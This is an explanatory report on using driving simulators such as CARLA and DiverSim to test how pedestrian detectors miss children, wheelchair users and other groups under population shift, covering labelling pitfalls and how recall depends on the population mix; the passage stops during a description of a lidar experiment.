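# Synthetic driving-simulator data for testing distribution shift in pedestrian detection

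## What is a population shift in pedestrian detection, and why test it in a simulator?

Pedestrian detection is the task of finding every person in an image of a street. Driver-assistance systems and automated vehicles depend on it to avoid hitting people, and they mostly use software trained on example photographs. Those photographs show some kinds of people far more often than others. A population shift occurs when the software is later used on a different mix of people, such as one with more children, or with wheelchair users when the training photographs had none. To find out which people the software then misses, researchers can use a driving simulator, a program that draws artificial street scenes much as a video game does and lets them choose which pedestrians appear.

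### From an image to a miss rate

A pedestrian detector takes an image and returns rectangular boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Whoever runs the detector picks a threshold and discards the boxes that score below it. Grading the rest requires the ground truth, which is the correct box around each person. Annotators normally draw these correct boxes by hand.

A predicted box almost never matches the true one exactly, so researchers need a rule for how close is close enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover together. If a true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and a predicted box of the same size sits 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Most evaluations require an IoU of at least 0.5, so this person counts as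 found. For a distant child whose box measures 20 by 50 pixels, the same 10-pixel error gives an IoU of 0.33, and the child counts as missed.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), a study of how body pose affects detection, uses the common matching procedure. The procedure sorts the predicted boxes by confidence and, starting with the highest, pairs each one with the true box it overlaps most, provided the IoU is at least 0.5. A second box on the same person or a box on another object, such as a lamp post, counts as a false alarm, and any unmatched true box counts as a miss.

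Suppose an image shows ten pedestrians and the detector returns twelve boxes, eight of which match a pedestrian. Recall, the share of pedestrians found, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. Precision, the share of boxes that match a pedestrian, is 8 out of 12, or about 67%.

These figures depend on the threshold. A lower threshold keeps more boxes, which tends to mean fewer misses and more false alarms, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. Detectors can instead be compared at a fixed false-alarm rate, and *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) treats one false alarm per ten images as reasonable for a real system. Average precision (AP) summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, compute it by plotting precision against recall at a fixed IoU requirement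 and taking the area under the curve. If the detector above returned only four boxes at a strict threshold, all of them correct, its precision would be 100% at 40% recall. Lowering the threshold would move it along the curve to 67% precision at 80% recall.

AP is awkward for comparing groups of people because it depends partly on false alarms. Suppose the ten pedestrians are eight adults and two children, and the detector misses one of each. The miss rate is 12.5% for adults and 50% for children, a gap that the overall rate of 20% conceals. But the four false alarms can't be divided between adults and children, because those boxes contain no person. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore compare groups by their miss rates.

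### When the people change, and when the street does

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with such shifts, including tumour slides and satellite images. Accuracy fell substantially in all ten, but they had chosen the datasets for that reason. They left out object recognition across different locations in BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, because accuracy held up. So a shift is a reason to test a detector, but it doesn't mean the detector will fail.

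A population shift is a change in the mix of pedestrians between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a detector might be trained on city-centre footage in which nine in ten pedestrians are adults, then used outside a primary school at half past eight, when most of the people crossing are children. Using it in the city centre on the same commuters, but at night and in fog, would be a scene shift, because only the surroundings have changed. Population shift also includes the extreme case of a group that never appeared in training, such as wheelchair users if the training footage had none.

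On real roads, changes in the pedestrian population tend to coincide with changes in conditions such as lighting. For example, children travel to school in half-darkness in December, so if a detector performs badly then, the cause may be the children, the light or both.

The research literature defines population shift differently from this report. Koh and colleagues reserve "subpopulation shift" for cases where every group appears in training and only the shares change. They treat unseen kinds of data as a separate problem, but acknowledge that a group with a tiny share of the training data falls in between. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, count groups with no training data as a form of subpopulation shift. *BREEDS* (2020) also applies the term to a self-driving car meeting unexpected weather, which is a scene shift in the sense above. This report's narrower usage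 is more helpful for pedestrian safety, since the question is which people bear the risk.

### Why street recordings answer the question poorly

Existing street footage contains too few pedestrians from some groups for the obvious test, which is to sort pedestrians into groups and compare miss rates. In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) labelled more than 90,000 people in six widely used driving datasets by age, sex, skin tone and means of transport. Children made up about 1% on average, ranging from 0.32% to 2.71% across the datasets. The share of people with dark skin ranged from 0.68% to 18%, and it exceeded about 3% only in the two datasets with American footage.

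Wheelchair users made up less than 0.1% of the people in each dataset, and two datasets had none. Multiplying these shares by the number of people the team planned to label in each dataset gives roughly sixty wheelchair users across all six. nuImages, one of the larger datasets, would have about ten, so a single miss would change the group's miss rate by about ten percentage points.

Even this count took special effort, because driving datasets mostly label people only as "pedestrian". Liu and colleagues point out that well-known datasets such as KITTI, Waymo and Cityscapes do not separate people with mobility aids from people without. They say the same of nuScenes, which seems too harsh, because *nuScenes* (2019) has categories for types of pedestrian and for mobility devices. However, its rarest category has only one label for every 10,000 in the most common.

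Adding the missing labels afterwards works only for people close to the camera. Fernández Llorca and colleagues set a minimum box area of 6,000 pixels because their annotators could not reliably judge the attributes of people in smaller boxes. That rule excludes almost four in five of the half-million people marked in the six datasets, and small figures are the hardest to detect.

The annotators also disagreed. Five of them labelled a shared set of people and agreed on age 94.7% of the time, but chance alone would produce 90.9% agreement because nearly everybody in the set was an adult. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.42 for age and 0.49 for skin tone. In a dataset of Beijing cyclists, the annotators marked skin tone as unknown for almost half of the people, most likely because the riders had wrapped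 up against the cold.

Researchers can deliberately film the people missing from existing datasets. Liu and colleagues did this in a Montréal car park, collecting over 28,000 labelled images of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes. The people filmed were graduate students who don't use mobility aids themselves and took turns with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. The footage is real, but the behaviour is acted, and the camera was on a four-metre pole, so the viewpoint differs from a car's.

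More footage and better labels would still not show why detectors miss some pedestrians more than others. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors overlooked children about 1.3 to 1.4 times more than adults. A child at the same distance fills fewer pixels than an adult, and detectors do worse on small figures of any age. Size is therefore a confounder, a factor that varies with the one under study and may be the real reason for the result. Other possible confounders are where children walk, whom they walk with and which parked cars hide them. A clean experiment is impossible with real footage because it would require filming the same second twice, once with an adult at the kerb and once with a child in the adult's place, under the same light and with the same traffic behind.

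### What a simulator offers, and what it costs

The experiment is routine in a simulator. The researcher renders an image of an adult on the crossing, swaps in a child or a wheelchair user, and renders it again with everything else unchanged. If the detector finds the adult and misses the child, something the swap changed caused the miss. The researcher can repeat the comparison in as many positions and weather conditions as computing time allows.

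The simulator can label pedestrians automatically because it already has the position of each person it puts into the scene. Along with the camera image, CARLA, the open-source driving simulator used in much of this research, can output bounding boxes, maps of the object type or distance at every pixel, and the pedestrians' skeletons. *Pedestrian Environment Model for Automated Driving* (2023) uses the distance map to discard labels for people hidden from the camera by other objects. Annotators also don't have to guess age or skin colour if the researcher records them once for each figure in the catalogue.

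In a simulator, testers can choose the population mix. DiverSim, a simulator from the Spanish research centre Vicomtech, generates pedestrians of different genders and ethnicities and with various disabilities in equal proportions, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Inclusive Simulator for Diverse Synthetic Pedestrian Data Generation* (2024). No street has such a mix, and it is useful because a group with only ten people in a real dataset can appear in ten thousand simulated images.

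However, ten thousand simulated images can show only a few dozen different people. The scenes in *nuCarla* (2025), a dataset made with CARLA, use 14 weather presets and 46 pedestrian assets. Each asset is a 3D model of a person with a fixed body, clothes and skin colour. There are 38 adults and 8 children, so however many images a researcher renders, every child in them has one of the same eight bodies and outfits. If a detector has trouble with one child's jacket, the results may make it look as if the detector has trouble with children in general.

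Rendered people also look different from photographed ones. *Virtual to Real adaptation of Pedestrian Detectors* (2020) reports that the difference is still significant with current rendering techniques, and that a detector trained only on synthetic images carries over to real ones less well than one might expect. The difference in a detector's behaviour between simulated and camera images is called the simulation-to-real gap. Koh and colleagues raise a related concern that artificial shifts in general allow clean experiments, but a model that withstands them may not withstand the shifts that occur in the real world. A simulator is therefore much better than street footage for finding out what caused a miss, but worse for estimating how often such misses happen on a real road.

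### Virtual pedestrians from 2007 onwards

Much of the early work used virtual people from video games. *OVVV* (Taylor, Chosak and Brewer, 2007) adapted a commercial game engine to test surveillance systems. It simulated several synchronised cameras filming virtual people and vehicles, added realistic defects such as pixel noise and lens distortion, and produced the true bounding boxes and outlines for every frame.

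In *Learning Appearance in Virtual Scenarios for Pedestrian Detection* (2010), Marín, Vázquez and colleagues asked whether virtual pedestrians could also be used to train a detector. They recorded pedestrians in the game Half-Life 2, trained a detector on them, and ran it on real images that the carmaker Daimler had recorded from a moving car. It performed about as well as a detector trained on real pedestrians.

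The same group, Vázquez, López and colleagues, then ran a larger comparison in *Virtual and Real World Adaptation for Pedestrian Detection*. They trained detectors on 1,208 pedestrians from each of three sources: the game, Daimler's footage, and INRIA, a collection of photographs of people in cities, on beaches and indoors. They tested all the detectors on Daimler images and averaged the miss rate over thresholds that gave between 0.1 and 1 false alarms per image.

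| Training pedestrians | Average miss rate, shape features | Average miss rate, texture features |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Life 2 (virtual) | 30.6% | 45.2% |
| Daimler (real, same source as the test) | 30.0% | 35.1% |
| INRIA (real, different source) | 41.1% | 35.4% |

With features that capture a person's outline, training on the game worked nearly as well as training on Daimler's own footage and much better than training on the INRIA photographs. The game was clearly the worst of the three with features that capture surface texture, so its figures evidently had realistic outlines but not realistic surfaces. The INRIA row shows that moving between two real cameras can hurt detection as much as moving from a game to a real camera.

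In *Learning scene-specific pedestrian detectors without real data*, Hattori, Boddeti and colleagues (2015) used a scene's geometry and simulated walkers to train a detector for a single fixed camera, without any images of real pedestrians. In *MixedPeds*, Cheung, Wong and colleagues (2018) pasted rendered people into real street images, using seven body models in nine poses with variable clothing and skin colour.

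Games also offered little flexibility, according to *Training and Testing Object Detectors with Virtual Images* (2017), because the researchers had not built the world themselves. Researchers then built virtual streets for the purpose, such as Virtual KITTI, which recreated real driving videos virtually. *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis* (2016), which introduced Virtual KITTI, acknowledges that it is difficult to judge whether conclusions from virtual data apply to the real world. CARLA appeared in 2017.

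Researchers have used virtual people both to train detectors and to test existing ones, and the survey *Synthetic Data in Human Analysis* (Joshi, Grimmer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes these uses. If training images are unrealistic, running the detector on real photographs reveals the damage. Unrealistic test images are harder to notice because they produce a miss rate that looks like any other. Exposing the problem requires a comparison with photographs of the same kinds of people, whom the real datasets lack.

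## How does a driving simulator produce labelled street scenes?

A driving simulator computes both the camera image and its labels from the same 3D description of the street. These automatic labels can still be wrong in ways that matter for a test, such as a box around a person hidden behind a wall. CARLA is a good example because its code is public and several research groups have described its faults and worked on fixing them.

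### One frame in CARLA

CARLA runs as two programs. The server contains the 3D world and draws it with Unreal Engine, a game engine. The client is a Python script that the researcher uses to control the server. In *Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving by Extraction of Object-Level Annotations*, Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila used this set-up to collect 10,099 images while a simulated car drove itself around a town with 150 pedestrians and 30 other vehicles.

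The server begins by loading a town with its roads, buildings and trees. Gannamaneni and colleagues chose Town02, a small town whose narrow streets bring pedestrians close to the car. People appear larger there, and models recognise them better than in towns with wide roads, so the choice of map alone affects the results. The available maps depend on the version of CARLA. Those for Unreal Engine 4 include small towns, motorways, farmland and a district of skyscrapers. The Unreal Engine 5 version has two maps, including an open-cast mine.

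Next, the client sets the weather and the position of the sun. *ARCANE-PedSynth* (Riaz, Wielgosz and López Peña, 2026), a program that generates pedestrian videos in CARLA, puts the sun 70 degrees above the horizon for a clear noon and 40 degrees below it for a clear night.

The client then picks pedestrian assets from the catalogue and spawns them, meaning it places a copy of each somewhere in the town. The example script from CARLA's *release 0.9.6* (2019) picks each asset at random and uses a controller to walk the pedestrian to a destination and back. A random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed, so a researcher who records the seed can recreate the crowd.

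A crowd drawn at random from a simulator's catalogue of pedestrians has the catalogue's population mix, which may be very different from that of a real street. Gannamaneni and colleagues had 26 assets, 20 adults and 6 children. If every asset is equally likely, about 23% of the crowd will be children, compared with about 1% of the people Fernández Llorca and colleagues labelled in real driving footage. Some pedestrians also fail to appear. Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues note in *Instance Segmentation in CARLA* that the server can't place a person where another object already stands. A tester who wants a particular mix therefore has to set the probability of each asset and then count who appears in the images.

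Once the scene is ready, the client advances the simulation clock. In CARLA's synchronous mode, the server waits for the client's command before each step. CARLA's labelling tutorial, *Bounding boxes*, uses steps of 0.05 seconds, which gives 20 frames per simulated second. Physics in this mode has been fully deterministic since version 0.9.12, according to corkyw10's *CARLA 0.9.12 Release* (2021). This helps when a researcher swaps one pedestrian and keeps everything else the same, because the traffic shouldn't differ between the two runs for reasons unrelated to the swap.

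At each step, three virtual cameras on the car save an image. One saves the colour picture that the detector will be given. Another saves a class map, in which each pixel's colour stands for a type of object, such as dark blue for cars. The third, a depth camera, saves the distance to whatever each pixel shows. If the cameras have the same position, resolution and viewing angle, a given pixel shows the same point of the street in all three images.

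### From a 3D person to a box in the image

A detector's ground truth consists of boxes in the flat image, so the client has to work out where each 3D person lands in it. CARLA's cameras follow the pinhole model, which treats the camera as a single point through which all light passes. The height of a person in the image is then

pixel height = focal length × height ÷ distance

with the focal length in pixels and the other two lengths in metres. The focal length depends on the width of the image and the camera's viewing angle. CARLA's tutorial computes it as the image width divided by twice the tangent of half the angle. For an image 1,920 pixels wide and an angle of 90 degrees, that is 1,920 ÷ 2, or 960 pixels.

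At a distance of 12 metres, an adult 1.8 metres tall is then 960 × 1.8 ÷ 12 = 144 pixels high, and a child 0.9 metres tall is 72 pixels high. An adult at 24 metres is also 72 pixels high, so replacing the adult with the child shrinks the figure as much as doubling the distance. Halving the number of pixels across the image, with the same viewing angle, also halves every height.

The client computes each pedestrian's 2D box from the 3D box that CARLA stores for that pedestrian. It converts the 3D box's eight corners into the camera's coordinates, projects them into the image with the pinhole formula, and uses the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest projected points to set the edges of the 2D box.

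This is quick, but the result encloses the corners of a 3D box rather than the outline of a body, so it tends to be loose. If a person's outline fits into 40 by 140 pixels and the projected corners span 56 by 150, a detector that returned the tight box would get an IoU of only 0.67.

A simulator can instead draw the box around the pixels that belong to the person. This box fits tightly, but when a parked car hides someone's legs, it covers only the visible part of the body, while a projected box would cover the whole body. If the car hides the lower half, a detector that marks just the visible half has an IoU of about 0.5 with the full-body box, which is the usual threshold for a match. The same detector can therefore have different miss rates on two simulated datasets because their makers drew the boxes differently, and the difference will be largest for groups that are often partly hidden.

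### People whom the camera cannot see

The tutorial's script keeps an object's box if the object is in front of the car and within 50 metres. It doesn't check whether a building blocks the view, and the developers mention that overlapping boxes need further work. Chaar, Raiyn and Weidl (2025), in *Improve bounding box in Carla Simulator*, call the resulting labels for hidden objects ghost boxes.

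In training, a ghost box, which marks a pedestrian who is completely hidden, gives the detector an image of something else, such as a brick wall, labelled as a pedestrian. In a test, each ghost box adds a miss that no detector could have avoided. Ghost boxes could also create a false difference between groups. A parked car that hides a child completely may leave an adult's head and shoulders in view, so children would have more ghost boxes and the detector would appear to miss them more often.

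Chaar and colleagues discuss two earlier methods for removing boxes around hidden objects. One compares the distance to an object's centre with the depth map at that point, and deletes the box if something nearer is in the way. It wrongly deletes the box when an obstacle covers only the centre, as with a pedestrian whose head and feet show around a sign. The other method keeps only objects that a simulated laser scanner hits. It is less accurate at greater distances and in fog, so it may remove boxes around people who are plainly visible in the camera image.

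Their own filter uses the class map. It counts the pixels in each box that have the right colour for the object and deletes the box if they make up less than 10% of its area, a threshold users can change. A second rule covers objects partly outside the camera's view, whose corners can land at negative coordinates and produce a box across most of the picture. Even when trimmed to the edges of the image, such a box is far too big and may contain enough matching pixels from other objects to pass. The filter therefore deletes any box that covers more than 70% of the image unless at least half of its pixels match.

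Chaar and colleagues trained a YOLOv5s detector on the filtered labels, and it reached a recall of 92.6% and a precision of 96.8%. These figures show that a detector can learn the labels, but they are only indirect evidence that the labels are right. The filter can also fail in crowds because all pedestrians have the same colour in the class map. If a child stands directly behind an adult, the adult's pixels can cause the filter to keep the hidden child's ghost box.

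### Telling people apart in a crowd

The class map shows which pixels belong to pedestrians but doesn't distinguish one pedestrian from another. Lyssenko and colleagues had this problem when they needed the distance to each person. Earlier work had estimated this distance from the pedestrian pixels inside a person's bounding box, which works for someone standing alone. On a busy pavement, the box also contains other people, some much farther away. For several pedestrians, the estimate was off by more than 20 metres, even when the boxes fitted as well as possible.

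They run the pinhole calculation backwards to find the point that each pedestrian pixel shows. For example, if a pixel is 100 columns to the right of the image centre, with a depth of 12 metres and a focal length of 960 pixels, the point is 100 × 12 ÷ 960 = 1.25 metres to the right of the camera's axis. Once the program has the point's position in the town, it finds the pedestrian whose 3D box contains it and gives the pixel that person's number. Repeating this for every pedestrian pixel produces an instance map, in which each person has a separate colour. This matching also removes cyclists, who share the pedestrian label in CARLA's class map.

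The method assumes that people's 3D boxes never overlap, and Lyssenko and colleagues leave hugging and other close contact to later work. This limits the method's use for studying children, since small children near traffic often hold an adult's hand.

Gannamaneni and colleagues needed to know which pixels belonged to each person and which asset that person was. They modified CARLA's radar into a sensor that sends 200,000 rays per scene from the car, with a range of 200 metres. Each ray stops at the first thing it hits. If that is a pedestrian, the sensor records the pedestrian's identification number, which can be used to look up the asset and its age, gender and clothing.

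The rays stop at walls, so the sensor can't detect someone behind one. But it can also miss people who are barely visible. It casts roughly one ray for every dozen pixels of the image, so a hand or a forehead showing from behind a van may fall between rays. Gannamaneni and colleagues accepted this because more rays would have taken more computing time. They used the sensor to study how the mix of people in the training data relates to a model's errors.

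CARLA *release 0.9.13* (2021) later added the missing function, a camera that records the class and a unique number for the object at each pixel. Researchers can use it to delete ghost boxes for people whose numbers don't appear in the image, and to draw tight boxes around the pixels that have a given person's number. Many of the problems in this section are therefore avoidable today, but they still affect older datasets and any script that follows the box tutorial as written.

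CARLA can mislabel wheelchair users. According to comments in its source file *WalkerBase.h*, a wheelchair attached to a pedestrian has no class in the segmentation map until a separate function adds it. Without that step, a box drawn from the person's pixels could leave out the chair, and a detector that correctly marked person and chair together would lose overlap only on wheelchair users. If the wheelchair's files are missing, CARLA spawns a pedestrian without a wheelchair and logs a warning. A tester who overlooks the warning could record walking people as wheelchair users.

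### Boxes too small for a human annotator

An instance map can also produce too many labels. In *DiverSim*, Iñiguez de Gordoa, Hormaetxea and colleagues draw a box around every visible pedestrian, however small. They point out that human annotators would probably have skipped the smallest pedestrians, who tend to be far away or just entering the picture. A miss rate over all these boxes isn't comparable with one from a hand-labelled dataset, and the team left out the smallest boxes when it compared groups.

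A minimum box size in pixels excludes short pedestrians at closer range than tall ones. Riaz and colleagues label a pedestrian only if the box is at least 15 pixels wide and 30 high. They halve both limits beyond 50 metres and label nobody beyond 70 metres. Their camera has an image 1,280 pixels wide and a 90-degree field of view, which gives a focal length of 640 pixels. At that focal length, a 1.8-metre adult meets the 30-pixel height limit out to about 38 metres, but a 0.9-metre child meets it only out to about 19 metres.

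The labels would then include adults at distances where children had been removed from the ground truth. A detector that missed those distant children would not be penalised, and the measured gap between adults and children would shrink. A limit on distance and on the visible share of the body is fairer for comparing groups, because it excludes the same positions for everyone.

### Age, gender and mobility aids in the labels

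To compare groups, a tester needs personal attributes as well as boxes. CARLA's *PedestrianParameters.h*, the source file that defines a catalogue entry, has fields for age, gender, walking speed and whether the figure can use a wheelchair. A script can read these fields and pick only children, for example, but the tester has to add skin colour. Iñiguez de Gordoa and colleagues are too pessimistic about gender and age when they write that CARLA doesn't label gender or ethnicity and that users can only pick assets at random and hope for a reasonable balance.

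Gannamaneni and colleagues recorded such details for every figure. A typical entry in their data describes asset 5 as a white adult woman with a green shirt and red trousers, and gives her position in the town, the sun's angle and the density of the fog. One wrong entry in such a list mislabels the figure every time it appears.

*SynPeDS* (2022) is a finished dataset rather than a simulator. It came out of KI Absicherung, a publicly funded project on safe AI for automated driving. Its developers rendered the street scenes with physically based lighting and supplied instance maps, 2D and 3D boxes, and body poses for some of the images. They also included extensive information about the pedestrians and their surroundings, and designed some scenes to cover conditions that endanger people or make detection harder. Users can select images by these properties to change the population mix of a test,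 but they can't render a scene again with a child in place of an adult. The developers state that the dataset isn't necessarily complete or free of bias.

DiverSim lets users control who appears in its scenes. Iñiguez de Gordoa and colleagues built it on Unreal Engine 5, with scenes at a zebra crossing, in a car park and at a pick-up point. A configuration file sets the weather, the time of day, the amount of traffic and the shares of people with wheelchairs, white canes, walking sticks, crutches or no aid. A user could make the shares equal, match them to a real town, or leave out a group by setting its share to zero. By default, the simulator balances gender, ethnicity and age.

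For each frame, DiverSim draws bounding boxes from the instance map and labels each person's gender, ethnicity, age and mobility aid. The mobility aid label comes directly from the object the figure carries or sits in. The other labels rely on the team's perception of each figure, which they had to judge only once per figure. DiverSim can also produce fisheye images, which are common in parking systems, by combining the views of six pinhole cameras.

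### A few dozen bodies

The catalogue of pedestrian figures limits what a tester can learn from these controls. If a tester divides the 26 assets of Gannamaneni and colleagues by age, gender and skin colour, some groups will contain only one or two figures. Rendering those figures a thousand times, in different places and light, narrows the uncertainty about how well a detector performs on them but barely reduces the uncertainty about the group.

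DiverSim has the same limit because its pedestrian figures come from CARLA. Agreement between the two simulators is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since both results may depend on the same figures. DiverSim also has few movements. Iñiguez de Gordoa and colleagues used a Microsoft Kinect camera to record the motion of walking with crutches, programmed the movement of the white cane directly, and made their own animation for wheelchair users. If a detector has trouble with one of these groups, the animation could be the cause. The team plans to add more clothing styles and people from different cultures, including veiled women.

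X-World, an extension of CARLA, offered wheelchairs and walking canes before CARLA itself added a wheelchair in September 2025. CARLA's wheelchair works with most of its existing figures (MattRoweEAIF, *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*, 2025), so a tester can show the same person walking and in a wheelchair. This comparison is close to ideal because the face and clothes stay the same. However, CARLA added only one wheelchair model, and a detector that copes with it may still fail on an electric wheelchair or a child's buggy-style chair.

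Researchers are also trying to enlarge catalogues automatically, for instance by generating new faces with a neural network and wrapping them around one existing 3D head and body. This varies the faces without anyone having to model new people, but it doesn't add body shapes, which probably matter more for detection when most pedestrians are 20 metres from the camera.

### Getting simulated pedestrians to cross the road

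CARLA's pedestrians also stay on the pavement unrealistically often. Riaz and colleagues report that only 9% of them cross a road, because the simulator's route planner treats the road surface as an obstacle. Testing a detector on such scenes therefore gives little evidence of how well it detects people directly in front of the car, who are the ones in danger.

ARCANE-PedSynth raises the crossing rate to between 40% and 75%. CARLA's own controller walks the pedestrians along the pavement, then the ARCANE-PedSynth program takes over and steers chosen ones across the road. Pedestrians can behave in twelve ways, including hesitating at the kerb, crossing suddenly and turning back halfway. The program also computes how soon the nearest vehicle would arrive and compares this with the time the pedestrian needs to cross plus a safety margin. The team used this system to make PedSynth++, a dataset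 of 533 video clips set in four towns and twelve kinds of weather.

Each figure follows one of five behavioural profiles:

| Profile | Share of figures | Walking speed (m/s) | Tendency to cross (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business person | 30% | 1.4–1.8 | 0.85 |
| Casual person | 25% | 1.0–1.4 | 0.70 |
| Young person | 20% | 1.2–2.0 | 0.90 |
| Parent with child | 15% | 0.8–1.2 | 0.60 |
| Elderly person | 10% | 0.6–1.0 | 0.50 |

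The behaviour profiles make the videos livelier but complicate comparisons between groups. A figure with the elderly profile takes 7 to 12 seconds to cross a 7-metre road, while one with the young profile takes 3.5 to 6 seconds. The elderly figures also cross less often. The two groups will therefore appear in different places and for different lengths of time, which could cause a difference in miss rate. Because the profile describes behaviour, a tester should also check that a figure labelled elderly looks old.

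Riaz and colleagues count 3,426 unique pedestrians in PedSynth++, about six per clip. They count each appearance separately, and because the catalogue has only a few dozen figures, the same ones must recur many times. The program that generates the clips runs on CARLA 0.9.13, which was released before CARLA added a pedestrian in a wheelchair. The program is useful for putting people in the road, but a tester who wants a particular population mix would still have to control which assets it spawns.

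### Recorded streets and generated video

Critics of CARLA object mainly to its appearance. Jadon, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *RealDriveSim* that CARLA's scenes look artificial and lack detail because the simulator's main purpose is to develop and test driving systems. They made a dataset of 133,780 frames with a commercial simulator from Parallel Domain. Like CARLA, this simulator places figures in a 3D world, renders them and derives the labels, so the labels are still exact but the pictures are better. The label for each box also records how much of the person other objects hide and how much the edge of the image cuts off, so a tester could exclude people who are barely visible.

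CARLA's move to Unreal Engine 5.5 brought more realistic lighting and finer surfaces, according to MattRoweEAIF's *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (2024). In November 2026, TIER IV (2026), the company behind the open-source driving software Autoware, announced that CARLA 1.0 supports Autoware directly.

Another approach starts from a real street. NVIDIA's NuRec, which has worked inside CARLA since version 0.9.16, builds a 3D scene from the camera and laser recordings of a drive. It can then render the scene from viewpoints the recording car never had, such as a camera mounted higher up. The street looks far more like a photograph because the scene is built from real camera images.

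The people in a reconstruction also come from the recording, which removes much of a simulator's advantage. Groups that are rare in street footage are just as rare in the reconstruction, and if no wheelchair user passed the car that day, none will appear. If one did, somebody still has to find and label that person, because a reconstruction captures shapes and colours but has no catalogue entry listing age or mobility aids. Those labels are open to the same doubts as labels on ordinary footage.

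Researchers can get around this by adding simulated pedestrians to the reconstructed street, as Radiance Fields' *CARLA Adds NuRec Support with V0.9.16* describes. They then know exactly who the added people are and where they stand. But everything in the picture looks real except the people under test. A detector might find them more easily because they stand out, or miss them because they don't resemble the people it was trained on, and neither result would be good evidence about real pedestrians. Cheung and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they pasted rendered people into street photographs in 2018. Comparing the miss rates for two added figures is safer than relying on either rate alone, provided that both figures look equally artificial.

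NVIDIA's Cosmos Transfer1, also part of the 0.9.16 release, changes the appearance of CARLA scenes. A user supplies a CARLA video and a text prompt, and the model generates a more realistic version, perhaps with different weather, light or buildings. The tester keeps CARLA's control over who appears and can reuse its labels only if the model preserves people's positions and personal features. If it shifts a distant child by ten pixels, the original box may no longer overlap the child enough, and if it turns the child into a short adult, the age label is wrong. MattRoweEAIF presents the tool as a way to expand training data and narrow the gap to real images, but gives no measurements of how well it preserves positions and personal features. A tester would need to check both, separately for each group, before treating the labels as ground truth.

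World models generate a car's surroundings without a hand-built 3D town. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test for Level 4* (2026) points out that the name covers quite different systems. It reports on Apollo World, which the Chinese company Baidu uses to test its driverless taxis. Baidu's Wang Liang argues that replayed recordings are inadequate because the people in them follow their old paths whatever the test car does, so nobody reacts if new software changes lanes a second earlier. His argument is strong for tests of how a car drives, but it matters much less for testing a detector on single images, where a pedestrian only has to be visible.

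Such a test depends far more on the labels, and generated video has a basic disadvantage there. A game engine draws each person from a list of objects in the scene, and the label comes from the same list. A model that generates pixels without such a list needs another source of labels. Developers might specify a box for each person they want, but the box then records what they requested, which may differ from what the video shows. They might also run another detector over the finished video. That would be the worst choice for a population test, because if the labelling detector misses wheelchair users, they are left out of the ground truth, and the detector under test is not penalised for missing them too.

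## How is a shift in the population designed and measured?

A tester can measure the effect of a population shift by changing the people in the test images, the training images, or both. These experiments test different things. If a detector scores worse on a street with more children, children may be harder for any detector to find, or this detector may have trained on too few of them, and better training data can fix only the second problem.

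### The score as a weighted average

Let q be a group's share of the pedestrians in the test, and R the detector's recall for that group. Overall recall is the sum of q × R over all groups:

overall recall = q₁R₁ + q₂R₂ + …

*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) applies the same rule to a model's average error. The rule is exact when each pedestrian belongs to one group and each group's share is measured in pedestrians, not images.

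Suppose a hypothetical detector was trained on images in which 10% of the pedestrians were children and 90% were adults, and it finds 70% of children and 90% of adults. On a test with the same mix, its recall is 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.88. On a test with equal numbers of children and adults, its recall is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.80. Recall falls by 0.08 even though the detector is the same and no child or adult has become harder to find.

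For two groups and a fixed model, the change in the score equals the change in one group's share times the gap between the groups' scores. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) prove this for prediction error in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*. In the example, the share of children rises by 0.4 and the gap is 0.2, so the score falls by 0.08. A shift can also make a detector look better. The same detector would score 0.896 if only 2% of the pedestrians in the test were children.

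For more than two groups, Kim and colleagues show that the change can't exceed the fraction of the population replaced multiplied by the gap between the best and worst groups. Suppose adults fall from 90% to 60% of the test, children rise from 10% to 30%, and wheelchair users rise from zero to 10%. That replaces 30% of the population. If recall is 0.90 for adults, 0.70 for children and 0.50 for wheelchair users, the limit is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The actual fall is 0.08, because most of the newcomers are children, who are detected more often than wheelchair users.

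Changing only the test mix is the easiest design because it requires no retraining, so it works even on a detector bought from a supplier. But once a tester knows each group's recall, the formula gives the score for any mix of those groups, so testing more mixes adds little unless the people in a scene affect one another's detection. This design also can't show whether different training data would have helped.

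### Separating a harder test from a badly trained detector

Suppose the developer now retrains the detector on equal numbers of adults and children. Recall falls slightly for adults, to 0.89, and rises for children, to 0.80. Testing both detectors on both mixes gives a grid:

| Children in training | Score with 10% children in test | Score with 50% children in test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.880 | 0.800 |
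| 50% | 0.881 | 0.845 |

On the even test, the retrained detector scores 0.845 and the original 0.80, so the wrong training mix accounts for 0.045 of the original fall of 0.08. The other 0.035, the difference between 0.88 and 0.845, remains because children are harder to detect than adults even for the retrained detector.

In the left-hand column, where the test has 10% children, the two detectors perform almost equally overall, although one misses 30% of children and the other 20%. A developer who tested only on this familiar mix would see no reason to prefer the detector that misses fewer children.

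Yücedağ (2025), in *OLISTER*, ran a grid of this kind in CARLA, varying the resolution of a laser scanner instead of the population. A simulated car carried four scanners in the same position, with 16, 32, 64 and 128 laser channels, so all four datasets showed the same scenes. Yücedağ trained a 3D detector on each dataset and tested each detector on all four.

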